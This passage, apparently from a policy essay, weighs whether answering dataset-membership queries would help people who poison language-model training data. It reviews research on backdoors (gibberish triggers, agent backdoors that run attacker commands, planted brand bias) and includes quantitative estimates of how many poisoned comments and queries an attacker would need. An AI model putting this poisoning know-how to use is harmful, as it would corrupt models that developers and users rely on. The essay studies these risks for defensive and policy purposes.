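Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, adapted the idea to authors who want to know whether a language model trained on their work. A novelist could use it as follows:

1. She collects passages from her published book and similar passages from unpublished drafts, which the developer cannot have obtained. She divides each set into two halves.
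2. A tester runs the first halves through the model and computes 52 membership scores for each passage. Some are based on the loss alone, and others on how the loss changes when the tester adds typos or swaps in synonyms.
3. The tester fits a linear regression to find out which scores best separate the book from the drafts. This step is necessary because a score that works on one kind of text often fails on another.
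4. The tester applies the resulting weights to the second halves and uses a t-test to check whether the book's passages score differently on average.

The t-test gives a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the developer had not used the book. Maini and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten random divisions of the passages and combined the results:

*p* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₁₀)

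This is a cautious way to combine p-values. Ten values of 0.05, each of which might look convincing alone, give a combined value of about 0.40.

They tested the method on all 20 parts of the Pile with the largest Pythia model, comparing 1,000 passages from the training data with 1,000 that were absent from it. The combined p-value was below their threshold of 0.1 for every part, and often around 10⁻³⁰. When they compared two sets of absent passages, it was always above the threshold. For more than half of the parts, about 100 passages were enough.

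Banaei and colleagues needed even fewer documents because theirs were so closely matched. With the ideal reference and a 5% false-positive rate, 13 pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted documents.

A poisoner who plants many pages also has a collection, and could keep similar pages offline for comparison. But they would learn only that the model had trained on at least some of the planted pages. To work out the inclusion probability, they would need to know what share of those pages were in the training data.

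*Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) estimates what share of a set of images was used to train an image generator. The method makes altered versions of the images with a different kind of generator and uses them as examples that the model was not trained on. It took about 42.5 minutes of computing on one large model, and its estimates were off by about six percentage points on average. That accuracy could help an artist find out whether a company used most of her portfolio or a small part of it, but it would not help a poisoner tell zero from an inclusion probability of 0.13%, the figure that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on text.

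### The comparison set

Dataset inference compares suspect texts with similar texts known to be absent from the training data. If the two sets differ in any other way, the test may detect that difference instead. Banaei and colleagues took groups of 13 arXiv papers that they had never inserted into the training data and compared them with Stack Exchange posts that were also absent. In more than 99.9% of trials, the test wrongly indicated that the model had trained on the papers.

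This happened because the model had trained on many other arXiv papers and became better at predicting arXiv papers in general. That general improvement (0.0421 in log-probability per token) was larger than the extra improvement from training on a particular paper (0.0232). Testing more papers would not fix the problem, since they would all share the general improvement.

Braun (2026) notes in *Excess Separability* that most public benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, lack a matching comparison set of questions that developers couldn't have used. Braun looked for traces of training in the internal activity of several open models instead of their loss. One result looked significant at first, with a p-value of 0.0075, but this rose to 0.0745 after Braun allowed for uncertainty in the correction for differences between the sets. Braun reached no conclusion on whether models carry a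 detectable trace of this kind.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make a more fundamental objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. To show that an accusation is probably not a false alarm, an accuser needs to know how the model would have behaved if the developer had left out the disputed text. Outsiders can't find this out for a commercial model because they don't have the rest of the training data and couldn't afford to train another model.

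Comparing a book with its drafts doesn't solve this. An author usually publishes the best draft, so a model might predict the published version better for that reason alone. Publication also changes what other people write. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because the web has many reviews, fan sites and encyclopaedia entries about him. A test based on the two names would wrongly suggest that the developer had used the books.

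This objection is strongest for famous works. Hardly anybody writes about the repair advice on a small bicycle site, so publishing it would have little effect on the rest of the web. But the site's owner probably doesn't have the hundreds of pages and matching drafts she would need for a collection test.

### Canaries and watermarks

Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that an author can solve the false-alarm problem by preparing before publication. For example, a newspaper could add a random nine-digit number, called a canary, to each article. If the newspaper later suspects that a model trained on an article, it can measure the model's loss on that article's number and on many other numbers it could have drawn, then check where the real one ranks.

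If the model never trained on the number, the real one is no more likely than any other to rank near the top. For a set of *N* possible numbers, the false-positive rate of a test that requires a place in the top *k* is therefore at most:

*k*/*N*

For example, if the newspaper compares 1,000 possible numbers and requires the real one to be in the top ten, the false-positive rate is at most 1%. The newspaper doesn't need to retrain the model or find similar articles, but it must draw the number truly at random, and the number must not influence what other people publish.

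The guarantee limits false alarms, but the test can still miss a canary that was in the training data. Text extraction may remove the canary, or the model may train on it too few times to be affected. An author can strengthen the trace by putting the same canary on many pages, but a pipeline that removes repeated passages may then delete it.

A watermark spreads a similar signal through the words of a text. Software uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and slightly favours green ones when producing the text. A model that trains on enough of this text will also tend to favour green words. In an example that Zhang, Das and colleagues cite, a short passage contained 28 green tokens where chance would have produced about nine. The probability of getting that many by chance was about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

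According to the same paper, testers can detect a watermark when it appears in as little as 5% of the training text. Getting a watermark into that much of the text might be feasible when a company trains an existing model further on a small dataset, but it is far beyond most authors and poisoners when the dataset is a large part of the web.

Authors who didn't prepare can try to make the model reproduce a long passage word for word. Success is strong evidence that the model was trained on the passage, because an exact match would be very unlikely by chance, but the attempt often fails. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 training texts that LiRA had correctly ranked among its top 1,000. They estimated that even the easiest would take more than 230,000 attempts.

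Poisoners can also add a canary, a random string, to a planted page and later test a model for it, with the same limit on false alarms as the newspaper. If the test found nothing, they, like the newspaper, wouldn't know whether a filter had removed the page, extraction had dropped the string, or the model had trained on it without a measurable effect.

### What a tokenizer reveals

Outsiders can learn about a developer's data from the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, without running the model. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters or bytes, merges the most common adjacent pair in a sample of text into a new token, and repeats this thousands of times. The order of the merges therefore shows which pairs were most common in the sample.

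Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used this order to estimate how much of the sample came from each language or type of text. A simple example with invented numbers shows the idea. Suppose the pair "th" occurs 30 times per thousand characters in English and twice in computer code, while a double space occurs 5 times in English and 40 times in code. If the tokenizer merged "th" first, then "th" must have been at least as common overall. The share of English, *e*, must therefore satisfy:

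30*e* + 2(1 − *e*) ≥ 5*e* + 40(1 − *e*)

This gives *e* ≥ 0.60, so at least 60% of the sample was English. A real tokenizer has thousands of merges, which together can narrow the estimate considerably.

With this method, Hayase and colleagues estimated that 39% of the training data for GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, compared with 47% for Mistral NeMo's. They also estimated that about 60% of the training data for the tokenizers of GPT-3.5 and the Claude models of the time was code.

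A poisoner could use estimates of the proportions in a tokenizer's training data to guess which kinds of text a developer values. But developers may train the tokenizer on different data from the model, or reuse an old tokenizer for several models. The estimates also give no information about particular websites or filters. Membership queries would be an inefficient way to learn the same proportions, since a poisoner would have to ask about a large, representative sample of texts.

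### Poisoning the tests themselves

Poisoned training data can also mislead outsiders who draw inferences from a model's behaviour. An author with a grudge might plant text that makes a model appear to have trained on her novel when it hadn't. Someone else might want to hide that a model had trained on a particular text.

Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Really is a Member?* that poisoned training data can mislead membership tests. They trained existing Pythia models further on a mix of ordinary text and 500 test passages, counting a passage as included if the data contained a text that shared seven consecutive words with it. They then replaced some of the training texts with poisoned ones, without changing which passages counted as included. The score of one of the best tests fell from 0.647 to 0.089. Random guessing would score about 0.5, so the test was usually wrong,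 not just uninformative.

Poisoning also defeated dataset inference. It raised the p-value for passages in the data from 0.007 to 0.999 and lowered it for absent passages from 0.952 to below 0.001. Mangaokar and colleagues also proved that whenever such poison exists, a test's accuracy on clean data trades off against its resistance to poisoning, so a more accurate test can be easier for a poisoner to fool.

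These experiments assumed that the poison was already in the training data, whereas an outsider would first have to get it through a curation pipeline. They also covered only the further training of existing models. But the risk still gives honest authors a reason to prefer a developer's answer over testing the model themselves, because poison that distorts the model's loss would not affect a developer's search of its stored text.

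Poison can also make membership easier to detect. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues reported in *Truth Serum* (2022) that poisoning less than 0.1% of a training set could make some inference attacks 10 to 100 times more effective. This mainly threatens the privacy of other people whose data is in the set. The method is much less useful for learning how to get text into the data, because it only works after the attacker has inserted poison.

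### What a query interface would add

Attackers can already learn something from these tests and from public filters, crawl indexes and server logs. How much more a dataset membership query would reveal therefore depends on what the attacker wants to know.

| What the attacker wants to know | What they can learn without a query interface | What exact answers would add |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a crawler visited their own page | The answer, from their server log | Nothing |
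| Whether a model trained on one planted page | A weak and often wrong signal | A clear answer |
| What share of many planted pages got in | At best a rough estimate, if the share is large | An accurate share, even if it is small |
| Which of other people's pages passed the filters | Almost nothing for a closed developer | Examples of what the pipeline keeps and leaves out |
| The rough mix of languages and code | An estimate, if the tokenizer is public | Very little |

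The saving could be large when few pages get in. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs when the model had trained on one document in every pair. If only one planted page in eighty reached the training data, the average effect would be 80 times smaller. The number of pairs needed grows with the square of that figure:

13 × 80² ≈ 83,000

A poisoner would need to plant that many pages, and have an ideal reference model, for an 80% chance of detecting that any had got into the dataset. With the published earlier model as the reference, they would need about 560,000 pages. With exact answers to membership queries, asking about 128 pages would give the same chance of at least one "yes". This rough calculation assumes that each page gets in independently and that the scores stay equally noisy, but the gap is very wide.

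A query interface would save attackers more effort than time. An attacker who infers membership from a model has to wait until the developer releases it. AB 412 would have tied requests to particular models, so an attacker using it would usually have had to wait for the release too. An interface that answered queries about newly collected data before training would be more useful to attackers, because they could learn from the results sooner.

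Poisoners who have planted a backdoor also have a test that honest authors lack, because they can try the trigger on the finished model. If the planted behaviour appears, they know that enough of their text got in. If it doesn't, they can't tell whether the pipeline removed the text or the model trained on it without learning the behaviour. With a membership query, they could find out which happened and decide whether to change where they plant the text or what it contains.

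The marginal leak also varies between developers, and is close to zero for a model with public data. If the weights are public but the data is private, outsiders can calculate the loss on any text and may have an earlier version of the model to use as a reference. If the model is fully closed, they may be unable to get the token probabilities that most of these tests require. Maini and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party, such as a law enforcement agency, could obtain that access and run the test for an author, but an attacker would be unlikely to get the same help.

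Large publishers can therefore get useful evidence without a query interface, especially if they have kept unpublished drafts or added canaries in advance. The owner of the bicycle site has only a few pages, so she would gain much more from a direct answer. An attacker who wanted to know whether a comment on her site had reached the training data would also gain much more from one.

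## How much the information helps a poisoning attack

The third premise of the leak argument is that learning that a comment reached the training data makes a poisoner's next attack easier or more likely to succeed. For the simplest kind of backdoor, the benefit is real but limited. With the filters that Graf and colleagues tested, perfect knowledge of what gets through could cut the number of comments an attacker must post from about 6,300 to about 350. Most of that reduction would come from choosing pages in English, which takes no inside knowledge. The information is more useful against a closed developer, whose filters might be much stricter.

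### How much poison a backdoor needs

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data. If that share determines whether an attack works, an attacker must plant more text to poison a larger model, which trains on more data, and needs to know roughly how big the dataset is. Souly and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned data or the number of poisoned documents. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's data at random positions. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest.

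The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack did not produce a working backdoor. In the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

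They found the same pattern when they taught an existing chat model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

If this holds for larger models, knowing the size of a dataset does little to help an attacker. The broad size bands in the European summaries would therefore be almost no help, and exact figures wouldn't help much more. Knowing whether documents got in is more useful, because an attacker with 100 documents in the data would fail and one with 250 would succeed.

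But 250 is not a universal threshold. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Their largest dataset was also small by current standards, since many developers report using more than ten trillion tokens.

A harder behaviour seems to need more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters to work as agents that type commands into a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program the attacker chose. A test prompt counted as a success if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries. When 0.1% of the training tokens were poisoned (about 500,000 documents), the attack on the largest model succeeded for 92.7% of prompts if the trigger was text that occurs naturally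 on the victim's machine, but for only 10.5% if it was a rare string in something the agent read.

Hu and colleagues then reduced the number of poisoned documents for the rare-string trigger. With 2,500 documents, ten times the number that was enough for gibberish, the agent ran the command for only 1.4% of prompts. With about 50,000 documents, the rate was 0.8%. They trained only one model at each level and attribute the lower rate with more poison to chance. A 1.4% success rate could still matter to an attacker if many people used the agent, but this backdoor is much less reliable than the one Souly and colleagues planted.

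### Poison that survives later training

Developers turn a raw model into an assistant by training it further on example conversations and on people's preferences between answers. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effects of poisoned data survive this further training. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then gave the models both kinds of further training.

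| Planted behaviour | Result after assistant training |
|---|---|
| Writing gibberish after a trigger | Survived, affecting up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating a confidential prompt after a trigger | Survived, and leaked more than a hand-written attack in models above one billion parameters |
| Complying with harmful requests after a trigger | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Favouring a product or a false fact, with no trigger | Survived as a consistent bias |

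The gibberish backdoor also survived when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically control 0.1% of the training data. Well-timed edits could poison about 6.5% of Wikipedia, which supplied 4.3% of the tokens in the dataset they used, so poisoned Wikipedia text alone could make up almost 0.3% of that dataset. Developers differ in how much weight they give to Wikipedia, and according to Graf and colleagues, it makes up only 0.067% of the documents in the dataset behind Olmo 3. A share of documents isn't directly comparable with a share of tokens, but the gap suggests that an attacker could badly misjudge a source's weight. Learning how many times an article appears in the dataset might correct that mistake, but learning only whether it appears would not.

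Graf and colleagues ran their brand-preference experiment on five model sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and at three levels of poison. The table shows how many percentage points more often each poisoned model preferred the promoted brand than a clean model of the same size did.

| Model size | Raw model, 0.001% poison | Raw model, 0.1% poison | Assistant, 0.001% poison | Assistant, 0.1% poison |
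|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Assistant training removed more of the bias from the larger models. At the highest level of poison, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the largest kept less than 15%. After assistant training, the amount of poison hardly mattered for the largest model. An attacker who used query answers to get a hundred times as much text into its training data would have gained 0.3 points.

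Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend. Their backdoor worked on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model and 92.7% in the largest, and it persisted through three stages of clean training. The two teams planted different behaviours and used different methods of further training, so it isn't clear which trend would hold for the much larger models that companies sell.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues rewrote poisoned pages this way, the gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents and the claims about brands survived in 65.3%. Rewriting can therefore make a membership answer misleading for a poisoner. A developer that searched only the rewritten text might answer "no" about a comment whose claim had survived, while one that searched the originals would answer "yes" about gibberish that the model was never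 trained on.

### What knowledge of the filters saves

At the inclusion probability (*p*) of 0.13% that Graf and colleagues estimated, getting 250 comments into the data would take about 250/*p* attempts:

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages

Only 3.4% of those pages have comments, so the attacker would post about 6,300 comments and skip the other pages. Doing this doesn't require a membership query, because anyone can see whether a page has comments.

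The remaining losses happen in text extraction and filtering. The table extends the published rates to attackers who know progressively more about the filters. Graf and colleagues did not make these estimates.

| What the attacker can pick out | Chance that a comment gets in | Comments needed for 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Pages that carry comments | 4.0% | 6,300 |
| Those that also pass the English-language filters | 9.8% | 2,600 |
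| Those that also pass the rule-based filters | 34% | 740 |
| Those that also pass the quality classifier | 72% | 350 |

Perfect knowledge of the filters therefore cuts the attacker's work by a factor of about 18. This is an upper bound for this pipeline, because no real attacker could identify every page that passes. Much of this knowledge is also easy to get, since an attacker can recognise an English page without help and can guess that very short or repetitive pages will fail. Knowing exactly how the quality classifier behaves would only halve the work.

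The estimates assume that each comment stays online until a crawler collects the page, that pages pass or fail independently, and that choosing English pages doesn't change how many pass the other filters. They also assume that sites accept the comments. Graf and colleagues found that only 23% of about 373,000 pages with comment software let people post without an account.

The most doubtful assumption is that a comment has as much effect as one of the documents Souly and colleagues planted. Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens and the simulated comments roughly 50, so it would take more than 30 comments to supply as much text as one document. If the amount of text matters rather than the number of documents, the attacker would need about 210,000 comments with no knowledge of the filters and 12,000 with perfect knowledge. Perfect knowledge would still reduce the number of comments by a factor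 of 18, but that reduction might then determine whether the attack was practical.

Getting this knowledge from a query interface would also take work. Since about 5.5% of existing pages with comments pass the filters, an attacker would have to query about 6,300 of them to find 350 that passed, which is slightly more than one query for each comment saved. A stricter filter doesn't change this ratio much. If only one page in 500 passed, knowing which ones would cut the number of comments needed by a factor of 500, but finding each one would take about 500 queries.

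Queries would still be worthwhile if they were much cheaper or safer than posting comments, or if the attacker could use the answers more than once, for example by planting several backdoors on the same pages or by training an imitation of the filter and applying it to pages they had never asked about. Under AB 412, the attacker would not have been entitled to answers about other people's pages.

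A poisoner would gain more by asking about a sample of their planted pages to estimate *p* than by checking every comment. If they already knew that *p* was 4%, they could post about 7,100 comments instead of 6,300 and be more than 95% sure of getting at least 250 into the data, without checking any of them. But with a closed developer they may have little idea what *p* is, since even the public pipelines that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues copied differed more than 70-fold in the share of pages they kept. An attacker who planned for the strictest filters would post far more comments than they needed if the developer's filters turned out to be lenient.

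Answers about 1,000 planted comments would settle most of this. If 40 were in the data, the attacker could conclude that *p* was probably between about 3% and 5%, and plan the next attempt accordingly. The answers would not show which filter had removed the other 960, but the attacker could plan without knowing that.

### What else an attacker might want to know

Inclusion is not the only thing a developer can keep secret. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report: When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, proposed a way to describe a poisoner's knowledge and abilities along four lines, whose initials give the name FAIL:

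- **Features:** which properties of an item the system looks at.
- **Algorithm:** how the system learns from its data.
- **Instances:** which items are in the training data.
- **Leverage:** which properties of an item the attacker can change.

The tests used older kinds of systems that sort items into categories. In one case, the attacker wanted an Android malware detector to pass a particular malicious app. The attacker planted harmless-looking apps that shared some of the malicious app's properties, so that the detector would learn to associate those properties with safe software. In another case, the attacker wanted an image classifier to misclassify a particular picture.

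| What the attacker lacked | Success against the malware detector | Success against the image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 70% |
| Some of the features | 3–12% | 63–71% |
| The exact algorithm | 33–35% | 65–67% |
| Some or all of the training items | 21–29% | 62–69% |

Hiding features protected the malware detector well but barely protected the image classifier. It also left attackers who knew only a fifth of the detector's features unable to judge accurately how well their attack would work. The attack succeeded 79% of the time on their own imitation of the detector but only 3% of the time on the real one.

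The answer to a membership query reveals whether a particular instance is in the training set. Knowing the full training set roughly doubled the attacker's success against the malware detector, because the planted apps worked best alongside particular apps already in the data. It made little difference against the image classifier.

Backdoors in language models seem to depend even less on such knowledge. Zhang, Rando and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the model's architecture, its tokenizer or the format of its later training, and three of their four attacks still survived that training. Hu and colleagues made similar assumptions. Both teams also assumed that the poison was already in the training data. A real attacker would learn whether it was from a membership query.

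### From one model to the next

A developer's answer about a finished model comes too late to change that model, so it is useful only if the next pipeline is similar. Suppose an attacker has a list of pages that passed the old filters, and a fraction *r* of them also pass the new ones. To get 250 comments in, the attacker needs about:

250 / (0.719 × *r*)

If nothing has changed, *r* is 1 and the attacker needs about 350 comments. If half of the pages still pass, the attacker needs about 700, a ninth of the number needed without the list. The list stops helping only when *r* falls to about 5.5%, the rate for pages chosen at random. A developer would therefore have to change its filters drastically to make old answers useless. Retraining a quality classifier on slightly different examples would probably not be enough, since a well-written page is likely to score well on both versions.

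Developers also reuse old data. A comment that entered one of Olmo 3's Common Crawl snapshots years ago is still there. If a developer confirms that an attacker's comment is in one model's data, the comment has a fair chance of being in the next model's data too, so the attacker can stop posting. The developer can remove the comment in the meantime, but only if it discovers that the comment is malicious.

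Because of the delay between models, an attacker might get only a few rounds of feedback before the developer's methods change substantially. A patient government could accept that more easily than someone who wants to promote a product before its launch.

### Who would want the answers

The best-known candidate is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian state media and other sympathetic sources in many languages. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that the network had 150 sites. A month earlier, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, had warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers.

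In April 2026, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) reported finding the network's articles in Common Crawl, along with signs that language models had trained on them. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes the network as "almost certainly intended" to shape what some models say.

If developers answered questions about whole domains, as the European Commission encourages, a network like this would need only 150 questions to find out which of its sites a developer had excluded. It could pass an ownership check because it owns the sites, and it could then move its articles from blocked domains to new ones. A developer could refuse to answer questions about sites it had blocked as propaganda, but if it answered everyone else, the refusal would be as informative as a "no".

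The network's operators can already get some feedback without asking anyone. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi describes searching for the network's articles in Common Crawl and then in Nemotron, a filtered dataset published by NVIDIA. The articles in Common Crawl fell into 17 groups by theme, and the search of Nemotron gave mixed results. The operators could run the same searches to see how their articles fare in a carefully filtered dataset, though they would not learn how OpenAI's or Google's filters treat them.

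It is less clear that training data is the network's main route into chatbots. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a page can influence them without entering the training data. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers that four AI assistants gave about the 2026 Latvian election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states, compared with 4.0% of the answers in Latvian. But the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations, and most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions. The researchers attribute the difference between languages mainly to how the assistants choose sources, not to coordinated interference.

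GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) also points to web search. In that analysis, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers to questions on contested topics. The researchers chose topics that mainstream outlets barely covered, so the models had few other pages to find.

People who want to influence what a chatbot finds through web search don't need membership queries, because they can ask the chatbot and see the result. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who published a web page ranking himself as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim less than 24 hours later. That speed suggests that the chatbots found the page through a search and had not trained on it, despite the title of Schneier's post.

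Opponents of AI companies might also want feedback. Poison Fountain, the service whose constantly changing pages turned up in Common Crawl, is part of a campaign that asks website owners to add links leading AI crawlers to poisoned data. According to Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, industry insiders started the campaign, and the one who spoke to the press works for a major American technology company. The campaign's supporters cannot easily tell whether the poison gets past a closed developer's filters. They could use a developer's confirmation that it did to recruit more websites, or change the text if they learned that it didn't.

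Companies might have the strongest financial motive. Zhang, Rando and colleagues point out that a business would benefit if chatbots recommended its products. This kind of poisoning needs no trigger and affects every user who asks about those products. A business could also afford to register its copyrights, and it could wait for replies. It would have to hide its purpose, but a manufacturer's request to find out whether a developer had used its product pages would look ordinary.

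There is no well-known case of an attacker using a membership query to plan or check a poisoning attack. This is weak evidence that nobody would, because closed developers have hardly begun to answer such queries. Someone may also have used an open dataset's lookup tool this way without leaving a public trace.

### Secrecy as a defence

Whether developers should keep their pipelines secret is part of an old dispute. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can replace a stolen key far more easily than the whole system. Many security engineers have since applied the principle to software, adding that outsiders can find and report flaws in a published design.

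The legal scholar Peter Swire argued in 2004 that disclosure improves security only when it helps defenders more than attackers. A hidden defence, such as a concealed pit, can work very well against an attacker who gets one try, but it works badly against attackers who can easily try again, learn from each attempt and share what they find, as they often can with software.

Poisoning a closed developer's data is more like facing Swire's hidden pit than a firewall, because each attempt takes months and the attacker learns very little from a failed one. By Swire's reasoning, secrecy about filters should therefore protect a developer for longer than secrecy about a firewall would. A query interface would weaken that protection by helping attackers learn from their failures, especially if it answered quickly and allowed many queries.

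Kerckhoffs's principle is a better guide to which defences a developer should build. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could strip comments from pages before extracting the text, or filter them separately. If the pipeline removed all comments, planted ones would have almost no chance of being included, and knowing about the rule wouldn't help an attacker. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which can stop a malicious command whether or not anyone knows how the poison got into the model. Both defences have drawbacks, since comments include useful writing and checks slow an agent down.

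The evidence on filters themselves is mixed. Suciu and colleagues found that keeping the features secret was the most effective protection for the malware detector they attacked, but it barely protected the image classifier. Secrecy also matters less against an attacker who only posts comments. Graf and colleagues found that feedback from public filters did not significantly help their simulated attacker.

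The same dispute arises over publishing research on poisoning. Souly and colleagues acknowledged that their findings could encourage attackers, but argued that publication would help defenders more, because an attacker has to choose the poison before the developer inspects the data and the finished model. The Poison Fountain campaign supports both points. According to Briefly, a paper on how few malicious documents an attacker needs, apparently the one by Souly and colleagues, inspired the campaign. But the campaign was public, and researchers soon found its pages in Common Crawl and tested filters on them.

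Membership answers partly reverse that order, because they let the attacker see the result of the developer's work before choosing the next poison. They could also help defenders. DFRLab was able to look for propaganda in Common Crawl because anyone can search it. If closed developers answered similar questions from researchers, the researchers could warn them about malicious sites their filters had missed. AB 412, however, would have let the owner of a propaganda site ask about any article with a registered copyright, but would have given a disinformation researcher no right to ask about the site.

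## Limiting who may ask, and how often

The fourth premise of the leak argument is that no safeguard can remove the leak without making the answers useless to honest askers. The simplest safeguards leave the answers unchanged and restrict who can ask, how much and when. They work well against an attacker studying other people's pages, but much less well against one asking about their own planted text, who needs only a few hundred answers and can often prove ownership.

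| Control | Whom it stops or slows | Who can still get answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per person | One person asking about thousands of items | Someone with many identities |
| Cap per work | Someone dating a crawl with many versions of one page | Someone with many different texts |
| Identity check | Anonymous askers and cheap fake accounts | A company or government that can supply real people |
| Proof of ownership | Someone mapping the filters with other people's pages | Someone who wrote the planted texts |
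| Fee | Attackers with little money | Attackers with a budget |
| Fixed response dates | Someone who uses each answer to choose the next question | Someone who asks everything at once |
| Log of queries | Someone who fears investigators | Someone out of their reach, or whose questions look innocent |

Requiring people to prove they own the pages they ask about would probably help the most. Without this rule, an attacker could use answers about strangers' pages to train an imitation of a developer's filters, or to work out when the developer last copied Wikipedia. But attackers could still ask about their own poisoned pages. For questions about whole domains, which the European Commission encourages developers to answer, a developer could ask the owner to post a code on the site, but the operators of 150 propaganda sites could do that as easily as the owner of the bicycle site.

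Fixed response dates slow down anyone testing a filter step by step. Finding a minimum page length among 1,024 possible values takes ten tests, or about two and a half years if the developer answers only four times a year, and the filter may change in that time. The developer could also withhold answers until it has collected the data for its next model, so an attacker could use them only for the model after that. Most authors could tolerate the wait, but copyright owners in the United States generally have three years to sue, and a long delay would use up part of that time.

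### How large a cap can be

Suppose a poisoner plants text on two kinds of website and wants to know which kind gets more of it into the training data. The true survival rates are 5% and 10%. The number of answers the poisoner needs for each kind is roughly:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two survival rates. Setting *z*₁ to 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and setting *z*₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one:

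(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.05² ≈ 430

The poisoner therefore needs about 860 answers in total. Smaller differences take many more:

| Survival rates to tell apart | Answers needed for each group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | 70 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 0.5% and 1% | 4,700 |
| 5% and 6% | 8,100 |

If the developer gave each person at most 100 answers, the poisoner could use 50 on each kind of website. By the same standard, those answers would reveal a difference only if the better rate were about 24% or higher.

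However, a poisoner doesn't need as much evidence as a scientific journal would require. They could choose the kind of website with more "yes" answers and toss a coin if there is a tie. With 50 answers for each kind and true rates of 5% and 10%, they would choose correctly about 83% of the time.

A few queries can reveal a large difference in filtering. If someone asked about 20 random Common Crawl captures, the chance of at least one "yes" would be 96% with filters like C4's, which kept 15.3% of such pages, and 4% with filters like DCLM-baseline's, which kept 0.2%. A query cap high enough to be useful to a working writer could not hide a difference that large, although requiring proof of ownership would force the attacker to test with their own pages.

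A cap of 100 answers would be enough for most novelists, but not for a newspaper with a million articles. If the developer raised the cap for everyone, a poisoner could get as many answers as they wanted. A low general cap would therefore need exceptions for large rights owners that pass further checks, such as publishers with a long public history.

The cap also has to count works instead of requests. AB 412's quarterly limit counted only requests, so a poisoner could have put all 860 texts in the first request and still had three requests left that year. With 5,000 texts in each request, they could have had 20,000 answers a year within the limit.

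### When the attacker registers the poison

The hardest case for AB 412's design is an attacker who writes the planted texts and then registers them with the US Copyright Office. This attacker owns the rights, and the definitions in the California Legislature's final text make no exception for works that someone published to manipulate a model.

Registration can be cheap because the U.S. Copyright Office lets people register many works together. The table uses current prices from the Office's *Fees* and, for artworks, from the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

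| What the applicant registers | Fee | Maximum number of works | Lowest cost per work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work by a single author | $45 | 1 | $45 |
| One work, standard application | $65 | 1 | $65 |
| Short online literary works | $65 | 50 | $1.30 |
| Published two-dimensional artworks | $85 | 20 | $4.25 |
| Photographs | $55 | 750 | 7 cents |

The option for short online works suits a poisoner best. It covers 2 to 50 texts of 50 to 17,500 words each, all by the same author or authors and first published online within the same three calendar months. Registering 860 texts this way would take 18 applications and cost $1,170, while 860 single applications would cost $38,700. The comments that Graf and colleagues simulated averaged 37.5 words, so most would have been too short to qualify.

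The same option would let the owner of the bicycle site register a year of weekly notices in four groups for $260, if each notice had at least 50 words. She could then use the answers to date the crawler's visit, unless the developer treated all 52 notices as versions of one work and gave a single answer.

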